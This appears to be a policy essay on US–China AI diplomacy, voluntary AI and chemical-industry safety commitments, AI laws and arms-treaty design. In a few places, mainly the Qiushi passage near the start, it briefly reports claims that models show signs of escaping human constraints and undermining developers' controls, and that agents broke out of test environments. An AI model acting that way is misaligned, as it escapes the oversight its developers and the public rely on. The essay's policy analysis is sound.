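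Bessent's version also resembles the proposals of unofficial groups, which had worked on human control of weapons for years, but each government could accept it without changing its rules. Beijing was repeating its 2021 phrase, and the Pentagon has required since 2012 that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. On the same day, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings on AI, after reports that the United States had signed a declaration with nine other countries (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). So in 2026, as in 2024, Washington did not offer chips in return for safety promises, and Beijing went ahead with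 the meeting anyway.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Scientists at the Shanghai dialogue had made a similar point about models undermining their developers' controls in July 2025, and some of the Chinese signatories advise the government, so the dialogue may plausibly have influenced the essay. But by November 2026 the news had widely covered agents breaking out of their test environments, so the idea could also have come from there.

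### Words and conduct

Most of these changes are only in wording. The Lima statement has no means of verification and required neither government to alter its forces. The incident channel may be the exception. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, said on Chinese television in early October that he understood it was already running, though nobody has reported its use. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer the Americans after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999, and in 2023 the Chinese military did not put through the US defence secretary's call about a spy balloon.

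Military practice may be moving the other way. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". Such a force can still keep a human in each decision, but that doesn't rule out mistakes, since humans were involved throughout when the patrol nearly boarded the wrong ship.

Washington and Beijing have changed what they do at home more than how they deal with each other. Five leading American developers let the government's testing centre evaluate their models, and since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting. These arrangements began as American policy. Chinese laboratories run similar tests, but the Asia Society found no Chinese body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models. The society thinks this gap, which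 also exists in Washington, will be a bigger obstacle than mistrust to turning leaders' promises into routine practice.

On this record, the unofficial dialogues deserve little credit for any change in either government's position. They may deserve some for the vocabulary and the short list of feasible topics that officials had available when they wanted to talk, though even that is inferred from resemblance and dates. Official talks have done somewhat better. Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence after months of direct American requests, including a failed meeting, and the two governments would probably have taken longer to set up an incident line if they had not already been using a trade channel. In both cases, the side that changed its position accepted something it was already more or less doing.

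### Delay, spying and the reply

Some critics would say even this is too generous, because the talks serve other purposes. American defenders of dialogue can sound as if they agree. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued at an event Chow covered that refusing to talk would cut Washington off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such remarks too, and as with the nuclear talks, supporters who present a dialogue as reconnaissance give them a reason to stay away or to send people who know little.

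Some agreements work between parties who spy on each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. An alert about a rogue AI agent is useful even if it also reveals something about the sender's laboratories, but the sender may keep quiet to avoid revealing it.

American hawks make the charge of delay, and Kimmel sets out their case fairly. They argue that drawn-out talks preserve the status quo, which Beijing often prefers, and that both governments may want to appear responsible without accepting a binding rule. They can cite a promise from Xi's 2015 visit that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on proving intent.

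Kimmel answers that export controls are already handled through separate economic channels and that some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, threaten both countries whatever else divides them. If Beijing hoped that talks would hold off American pressure, it has had little success so far. On 8 September 2026, with the dialogue agreed in principle, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and in November Washington tightened the chip curbs in the week of a summit.

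The worry about delay is stronger for safety rules at home. In September Trump approved the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Talks with Beijing could let a president look active on AI risk while asking nothing more of American companies. There is no sign yet that talks have displaced a rule Washington would otherwise have passed, and the June order followed the May summit. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the companies were missing from the arrangement and would compete about as hard as before.

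Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people active in unofficial (Track 2) dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought official dialogue was more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful on almost every topic. The samples are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's personal contacts, but the difference is a reason for caution when Track 2 participants report that their talks have worked.

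## Whether firms change by joining safety programmes and standards bodies

The companies missing from the US–China incident channel do sign voluntary safety commitments, join industry bodies and send engineers to the committees that write technical standards. The most thorough tests of whether joining such programmes changes a firm come from the American chemical industry. The US government has collected figures on plants' toxic emissions since 1987, so outsiders can compare members of a safety programme with similar firms that didn't join.

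### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

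The programme's six codes contain more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning and pollution prevention. They specify what a firm must organise but set no required results. A member has to work continually on reducing its waste, for example, but it sets its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could advise or embarrass laggards, but it expelled nobody for falling short.

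King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released / reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the size of spill that a firm must report to the authorities. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This avoids penalising a plant for being large or for making a product that is dirty to produce.

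Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than similar firms. A simple comparison of emissions would therefore have made the programme look bad even if it worked. King and Lenox compared how much firms improved from one year to the next instead:

improvement = a + b × member + controls

Members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. However, that second estimate relies only on firms that joined or left after the programme began, and there were few of them, since membership only rose from 130 firms to 160. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members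 continued at their old pace, possibly because the programme turned critics' attention to the firms outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the selection effect more directly, with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more willing to join, but would not directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. Any difference in the Louisiana plant's pollution that follows from the New Jersey pressure can then be attributed to membership. Their other instruments included whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

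Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline. The method assumes that techniques do not spread between a firm's plants. If Dow's engineers took a new process from New Jersey to Louisiana, pressure to cut pollution in New Jersey would also reduce it in Louisiana, whether or not Dow had joined. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no effect on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in pollution per worker in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found a reduction.

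The main evidence in the programme's favour is a reduction in accidents, though the direction of this effect is more credible than its size. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent from the same starting rate. They also estimated that the programme prevented 5.75 accidents of the kinds its codes address per 100 plants. That is more than the estimated reduction in all accidents, which is possible only if other kinds of accident became more common.

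A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours. Members had a selfish reason to copy one another's safety practices but less reason to spend money on cleaner air.

From 2005 the association made members hire outside auditors to certify their management systems, which removed one of the main objections to the early programme, that nobody checked. Yet *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for managing pollution,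 and a firm with a well-documented system can still pollute heavily.

### Why joining can replace improvement

Joining a programme changes how outsiders treat a firm. King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. After an accident, a member can also argue in court that it followed accepted practice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cleaning up a plant costs 10, while doing nothing costs 15 in inspections, lawsuits and protests. The owner cleans up. A programme then offers membership for 2, which reduces the cost of doing nothing to 6. Joining and doing nothing now costs 8 in total, less than cleaning up, so the owner does that and the plant is dirtier than it would have been without the programme.

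*Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reported that plants in Responsible Care received fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency. The programme may also have reassured the public and investors. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed the programme. The programme thus protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its purposes, without improving its members' emissions.

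King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up to oversee one another's reactors. It had few members, and they competed little. The institute also had a government regulator behind it. It twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An article from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, similarly concludes from several industries that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

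### The White House promises

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more firms followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who steals them has the model. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and no procedure for checking them.

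Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits their other figures. Some firms may protect their weights well but not publish how, since the details could help a thief.

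Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4 per cent on average, and the other firms 40.7 per cent. Membership may not explain the difference, although the forum publishes technical reports that help companies comply. Its four founders made these promises before it existed, and Amazon and Meta joined only seven months before the scoring ended. The scores can't show how much any company changed, because they cover conduct at a single date and include no firms outside the commitments for comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore ask companies to report what they did differently because of a promise.

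One of the 30 questions was whether a company had set up or joined a forum for sharing information about risks. All 16 companies passed because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models. But the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had separate agreements that let officials examine their models. The other 14 had kept the promise to join, but joining did little for safety by itself.

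### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls for each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework must set the level at which risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below that level.

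Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The table combines this count with METR's list of missing frameworks from its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Published before the Seoul summit | Published after it | No framework for severe risks |
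|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The middle column is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what companies do. More than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days around the Paris summit. We would not expect several firms to finish in the same week if they had been acting only on their own inclination. They had publicly promised two governments that they would meet a deadline, which is a form of social influence.

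The frameworks' contents are less impressive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Like the chemical codes, they let the company decide what is enough. Stelling and colleagues add that a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its document.

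### Chinese laboratories

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI were the three Chinese firms that signed in Seoul. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none had published a framework by November 2025, and neither had five of the other 17 signers. The Chinese firms were therefore more likely to break the promise, but three companies are too few to show much. All three were also much smaller than Google or Microsoft, and smaller Western signers such as Mistral and Inflection had not published frameworks either.

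Zhipu's case is the most informative about dialogue. Its chief executive signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and the company signed the Seoul text two months later. Both texts called for limits on dangerous AI, but over the next year and a half Zhipu did not publish its own rules for staying within them.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. The following July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It resembles the Western documents, with thresholds for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. No Chinese firm was on the first list of signatories to the European code of practice, according to TechInformed.

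### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and its code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts, mostly academics, led the drafting of the code, which began in September 2024 and involved close to a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. The leading developers also met the drafters separately. After three drafts, the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

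About 26 companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest, which covers transparency and copyright, "overreach".

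Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show by other means that it complies with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Members of the chemical industry's programme also got fewer planned inspections, but regulators had not publicly promised this. Because the EU openly offers lighter enforcement, a signature is weak evidence that a company has come to believe in the rules.

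Mistral has nonetheless signed the code, after signing the Seoul commitments and publishing no framework. The code requires companies with the most advanced models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The public may never see the framework, but a regulator can ask for it.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The duties cover risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Two days earlier, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had published an account of how its work matched the code. The company had a year to write the account and finished it as the penalties approached.

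OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the first enforcement case, had both signed the code in full. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to safety incidents at the two companies, and the Commission was still questioning them in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Critics in Brussels say the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few staff (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Even a slow investigation is a stronger threat than members of the chemical programme faced, because that programme never expelled a member.

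### Did the labs move, or the texts?

A company may accept a rule because the company has changed or because the rule has, and the drafts of the European code show both. The first draft, from November 2024, named six risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research. The final text requires all of them to assess only cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leaves each company to identify further risks. Companies had pressed for a shorter and more flexible text, and civil society groups objected to the narrower list. The drafters also heard from hundreds of other people, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to lobbying.

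Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in June 2023, using documents released by the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. The European Parliament's text that month did not classify these systems as high-risk in themselves and gave their developers separate, lighter duties. By the time OpenAI signed the code in 2025, the law behind it had already moved part of the way towards the company's position.

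Many of the safety ideas also came from the labs. Anthropic's 2023 framework set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine of the 12 frameworks that METR compared contain such thresholds. Signatories to the European code agree to set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and California's law requires large developers to describe their thresholds. These texts mostly describe what the leading labs were already doing, while the firms that wrote their first framework after Seoul changed more.

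Companies have their strongest position in the technical committees. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. JTC 21, a committee run by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members, of whom 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society. The count does not measure how much influence each group had, and company engineers often know the subject best.

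The committee's work ran well behind schedule. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU has since delayed the main ones to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Standards are slow to write anywhere, so firms on the committee may not have wanted the delay, but firms that disliked the rules gained at least a year. Taking part in writing a rule can therefore help a reluctant company even if the company never changes the rule's content.

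The US government also applied pressure over the code and, according to Bertuzzi, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. That charge is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign, which in itself brought no penalty.

### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google moved towards a rule that it had opposed. It helped to found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and published a framework days before the Seoul summit. In February 2025 Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called the draft European code a step in the wrong direction. At the end of July Google announced that it would sign, but repeated its worry that the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Because Google still held that worry, strategic calculation explains the decision better than persuasion does. The code's text had also changed since February, and the first duties under the law were about to apply.

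The code may also have led Google DeepMind to add harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. The company did so in its third framework, published in September 2025, two months after the final code made manipulation one of four compulsory risks. It had studied manipulation for years and presented the addition as a result of its own research. METR's comparison of frameworks shows that OpenAI and Anthropic, which also signed the code, did not list manipulation in theirs. Either Google was responding to the code and the others were meeting the same duty elsewhere, or the timing was a coincidence. Internal drafts from the summer of 2025 would help show which.

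Anthropic moved away from a rule it had written itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. METR's *Published company policies* lists three updates between October 2024 and May 2025, followed by version 3.0 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues noted that version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

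Anthropic said that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. The chemical firms faced the same collective problem, since each would have liked all of them to improve but gained little from improving alone. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could equally have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 the company had more to lose from pausing, because its models were closer to the thresholds and its revenue was much larger.

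The change fits poorly with the Seoul text, under which Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the text also lets companies change their approach as the science evolves if they publish their reasons. Anthropic did so, which means it followed the procedure but dropped much of what it had committed to.

Throughout this period Anthropic belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, had signed the White House, Seoul and European texts, and was in regular contact with government testers. If contact with people who care about safety held companies to their promises, it should have done so here. Anthropic might have dropped more of its promises without that contact, but nobody can test this. Competition is the simplest explanation for the timing.

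The company moved in the other direction on legislation, endorsing California's safety bill in September 2025, five months before it dropped its promise to pause. The two positions are consistent, because a firm that thinks a promise is useless unless its rivals are also bound by it has good reason to want a law.

xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code at the end of July 2025, then weakened its own commitment to outside testing in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the version of xAI's framework published that month with the draft from February. The draft had committed xAI to having outside teams test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. A researcher who looked only at the signature would have concluded that xAI was becoming more committed to outside checks.

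### What the law added

California's legislature passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down and to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it lukewarm support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill he signed a year later, SB 53, dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, so here too the text was changed in the companies' favour before most of them accepted it.

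SB 53 still has a legal force that the Seoul commitments lacked. Since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish a framework and follow it, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that some companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why. They also point out that when a framework is vague, it is legally unclear what would violate it.

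Fining companies for breaking their own promises could lead them to promise less. Anthropic removed its pause commitment the month after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law caused this, and the company gave a different reason. Lawyers are also likely to take more interest in what a company writes if a regulator will enforce it. A law that set the minimum content of these commitments would reduce the problem.

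Laws of this kind also miss many of the firms that broke the Seoul promise. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little about small firms without frameworks. Most of the companies it covers had already published frameworks. So far, the law has mainly made it harder for them to withdraw those frameworks or change them quietly, which may matter more as competition grows.

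New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, put the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Such fines are small for the largest developers, so the laws probably work more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits.

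Illinois restored part of what California dropped. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Whether the audits change conduct will depend on what the auditors examine. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, outside reviewers looked at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The chemical industry's auditors did much the same after 2005, with no measurable effect. An audit that tested whether safeguards stop misuse, or whether a thief could steal the weights, would have a better chance of changing conduct.

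The federal government has stayed with voluntary arrangements. A pact President Trump announced in September 2026 lets technology companies regulate themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The nuclear power institute worked with a strong regulator behind it, and the chemical programme's experience suggests the pact will do little unless companies expect state or European authorities to act when they fall short.

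## Wide slow forums and small fast ones: theory and the record of arms treaties

The Seoul commitments attracted twenty companies partly because each could decide for itself which risks were intolerable. Governments negotiating treaties face the same trade-off between strictness and membership. Every state may accept a weak text that changes little, while a strict one may lose the states whose conduct causes most of the trouble. The evidence from China, the labs and the US–China talks does not justify confidence that more talking will win over holdouts, so it matters what organisers lose by going ahead with fewer members.

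### Members and depth

The depth of an agreement is how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used this idea in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) to explain why states keep most of their treaty promises. They argued that many treaties require little that members weren't already doing. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they examined how depth relates to membership.

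Suppose, with invented figures, that five states would accept cuts in some dangerous activity of up to 30, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. If all five must agree on one rule, the least willing can veto any cut above 5 per cent. If the first three go ahead alone, they can agree on 20. Downs and his colleagues argued that a body ends up with deeper cooperation if it starts with its most willing members and admits the others over time than if it admits everybody at the start. Newcomers have to accept the existing rule and cannot later lower it without the founders' consent. The state that would have chosen 10 will join at 20 only if membership is worth something to it, such as market access or a vote.

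Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on the assumption that every member accepts the same rule. If members can take on different duties, the trade-off disappears for a large class of agreements. The five states above could all sign one treaty that sets a different cut for each.

Adding a reluctant member can even lead the keen members to cut more. Suppose each state gains 1 for every unit cut by any state, and a keen state loses x²/2 by cutting x units, so its loss from the next unit is x. Two keen states acting together should each cut 2 units, the point at which the loss from the next unit equals their combined gain of 2. Now suppose a third state joins that loses four times as much from a cut of the same size. Each unit now benefits three members, so the keen states should cut 3 units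 each and the newcomer 3/4. Total cuts rise from 4.25, including the 0.25 that the third state would have cut alone, to 6.75.

The keen states might still not sign, because each one's net gain is the same before (4.25 − 2 = 2.25) and afterwards (6.75 − 4.5 = 2.25). The newcomer's net gain rises from 4.125 to 5.625, so it gets the whole benefit and would have to pay the others or accept a bigger cut. States can also object when a treaty gives countries different duties, though not always. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and later money, and every UN member joined. But before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which exempted developing countries from binding cuts, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind.

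Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues examined the trade-off statistically in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), using more than 200 global environmental treaties. They split depth into separate design features and tested how each affected the number of countries that joined. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement clauses had no such effect, while offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes were associated with higher membership. They concluded that negotiators don't always have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

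Safety advocates would most like the finding about monitoring to be true, but it may reflect a selection effect. Negotiators usually know which clauses the important states would refuse and drop them before the text is final, so the remaining monitoring clauses are ones those states could tolerate. Environmental inspectors also threaten fewer secrets than weapons inspectors. The result for assistance is easier to believe, because poor countries have an obvious reason to join a treaty that pays them.

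### An invented comparison

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice between a wide forum and a club. Total risk from a dangerous activity is 100 points a year. A wide forum covers 90 per cent of the activity and cuts the risk from that share by 5 per cent, which removes 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 points a year. A club covers 60 per cent and cuts the risk by 20 per cent, which removes 12 points. Some of the activity may then move to countries outside the club, or outsiders may expand theirs to take advantage. If this leakage cancels half of the gain, the club still removes 6 points a year. The wide forum takes five years to reach agreement, and the club takes one.

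| Case | Points removed per year | Years in force out of ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide forum | 4.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Club, half the gain leaks | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Club, 90 per cent leaks | 1.2 | 9 | 10.8 |

The result depends mainly on leakage. The club beats the wide forum over ten years as long as less than about 79 per cent of its gain leaks away. Speed matters less, because a wide forum that also took only one year would still total 40.5, against the club's 54. Depth matters more than speed, since the wide forum would draw level if it cut risk by 12 per cent instead of 5.

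When leakage is high, the better forum depends on the time horizon. At 70 per cent leakage, the club stays ahead for the first 21 years and then falls behind for good. At 90 per cent, the wide forum overtakes it in the seventh year. If the danger is expected within five years, the club is the better choice at almost any level of leakage, since the wide forum would have produced nothing by then.

Leakage could also be negative, because states outside the club might copy it. If those states, which account for 40 per cent of the activity, cut their own risk by 5 per cent as a result, the club would gain another 2 points a year without admitting any of them. The best evidence on whether outsiders do this comes from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

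### Leaving the consensus forum

In the 1990s governments discussed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The members decide by consensus. Experts began preparing stricter mine rules in 1994, and the members adopted them, including the nine-year delay that China used, on 3 May 1996. By then about forty governments wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada invited them to Ottawa that October, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even his allies by asking everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated.

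Austria wrote the drafts of the mine ban treaty. Governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban to take a full part in the final negotiation, held in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States joined late. It wanted an exception for Korea, permission to keep anti-personnel mines packed with anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay before the main duties applied. The others refused, and President Clinton declined to sign. In Geneva, where decisions required consensus, the same American requests would have either blocked the treaty or been written into it.

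Cluster munitions followed a decade later. These weapons scatter small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, and as their conference closed Norway announced that it would start separate talks. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments set the goal of a treaty, and 107 adopted it in Dublin in May 2008.

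| Rule | Who negotiated | From first meeting to text | Members today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter CCW mine rules | All CCW members, by consensus | About 27 months, to May 1996 | Just over 100, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan |
| Ottawa mine ban | States that wanted a ban | 11 months, to September 1997 | About 160, with none of those five |
| Cluster munitions ban | States that wanted a ban | 15 months, to May 2008 | About 110, with none of those five |
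| Autonomous weapons | All CCW members, by consensus | 150 months by November 2026, with no treaty | None |

On mines, the wide forum took only 16 months longer than the club, not four years, and its rules bound all the great powers, which the Ottawa treaty still does not. Governments could also join both. States that belong to both sets of rules have given up their mines, and those that belong only to the weaker set at least may not lay undetectable ones.

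The consensus rule also protected the stricter treaty on cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States, supported by other large producers, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, most of which had joined the stricter treaty, blocked the proposal because they thought a weaker rule would make the newer weapons seem acceptable.

### What the holdouts did

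The Ottawa treaty led its members to do more than they would have done anyway, although many of them had never owned large numbers of anti-personnel mines. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and Italy, once one of the largest exporters, closed its mine industry. More than fifty countries made these mines before the 1990s. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners, now lists about a dozen, and open trade between governments has almost stopped.

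Several holdouts followed part of the treaty without signing it. China stopped exporting mines. The United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War, stopped exporting them in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997. The treaty cannot have caused the American export ban, which came four years before the Ottawa meeting. American policy in 2014 is better evidence of the treaty's influence. That June, at a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, an American delegation announced that Washington would not produce or acquire any mines that the treaty forbids. In September President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except Korea. The June announcement, made to the members in the treaty's terms, shows that Washington had taken notice of the treaty.

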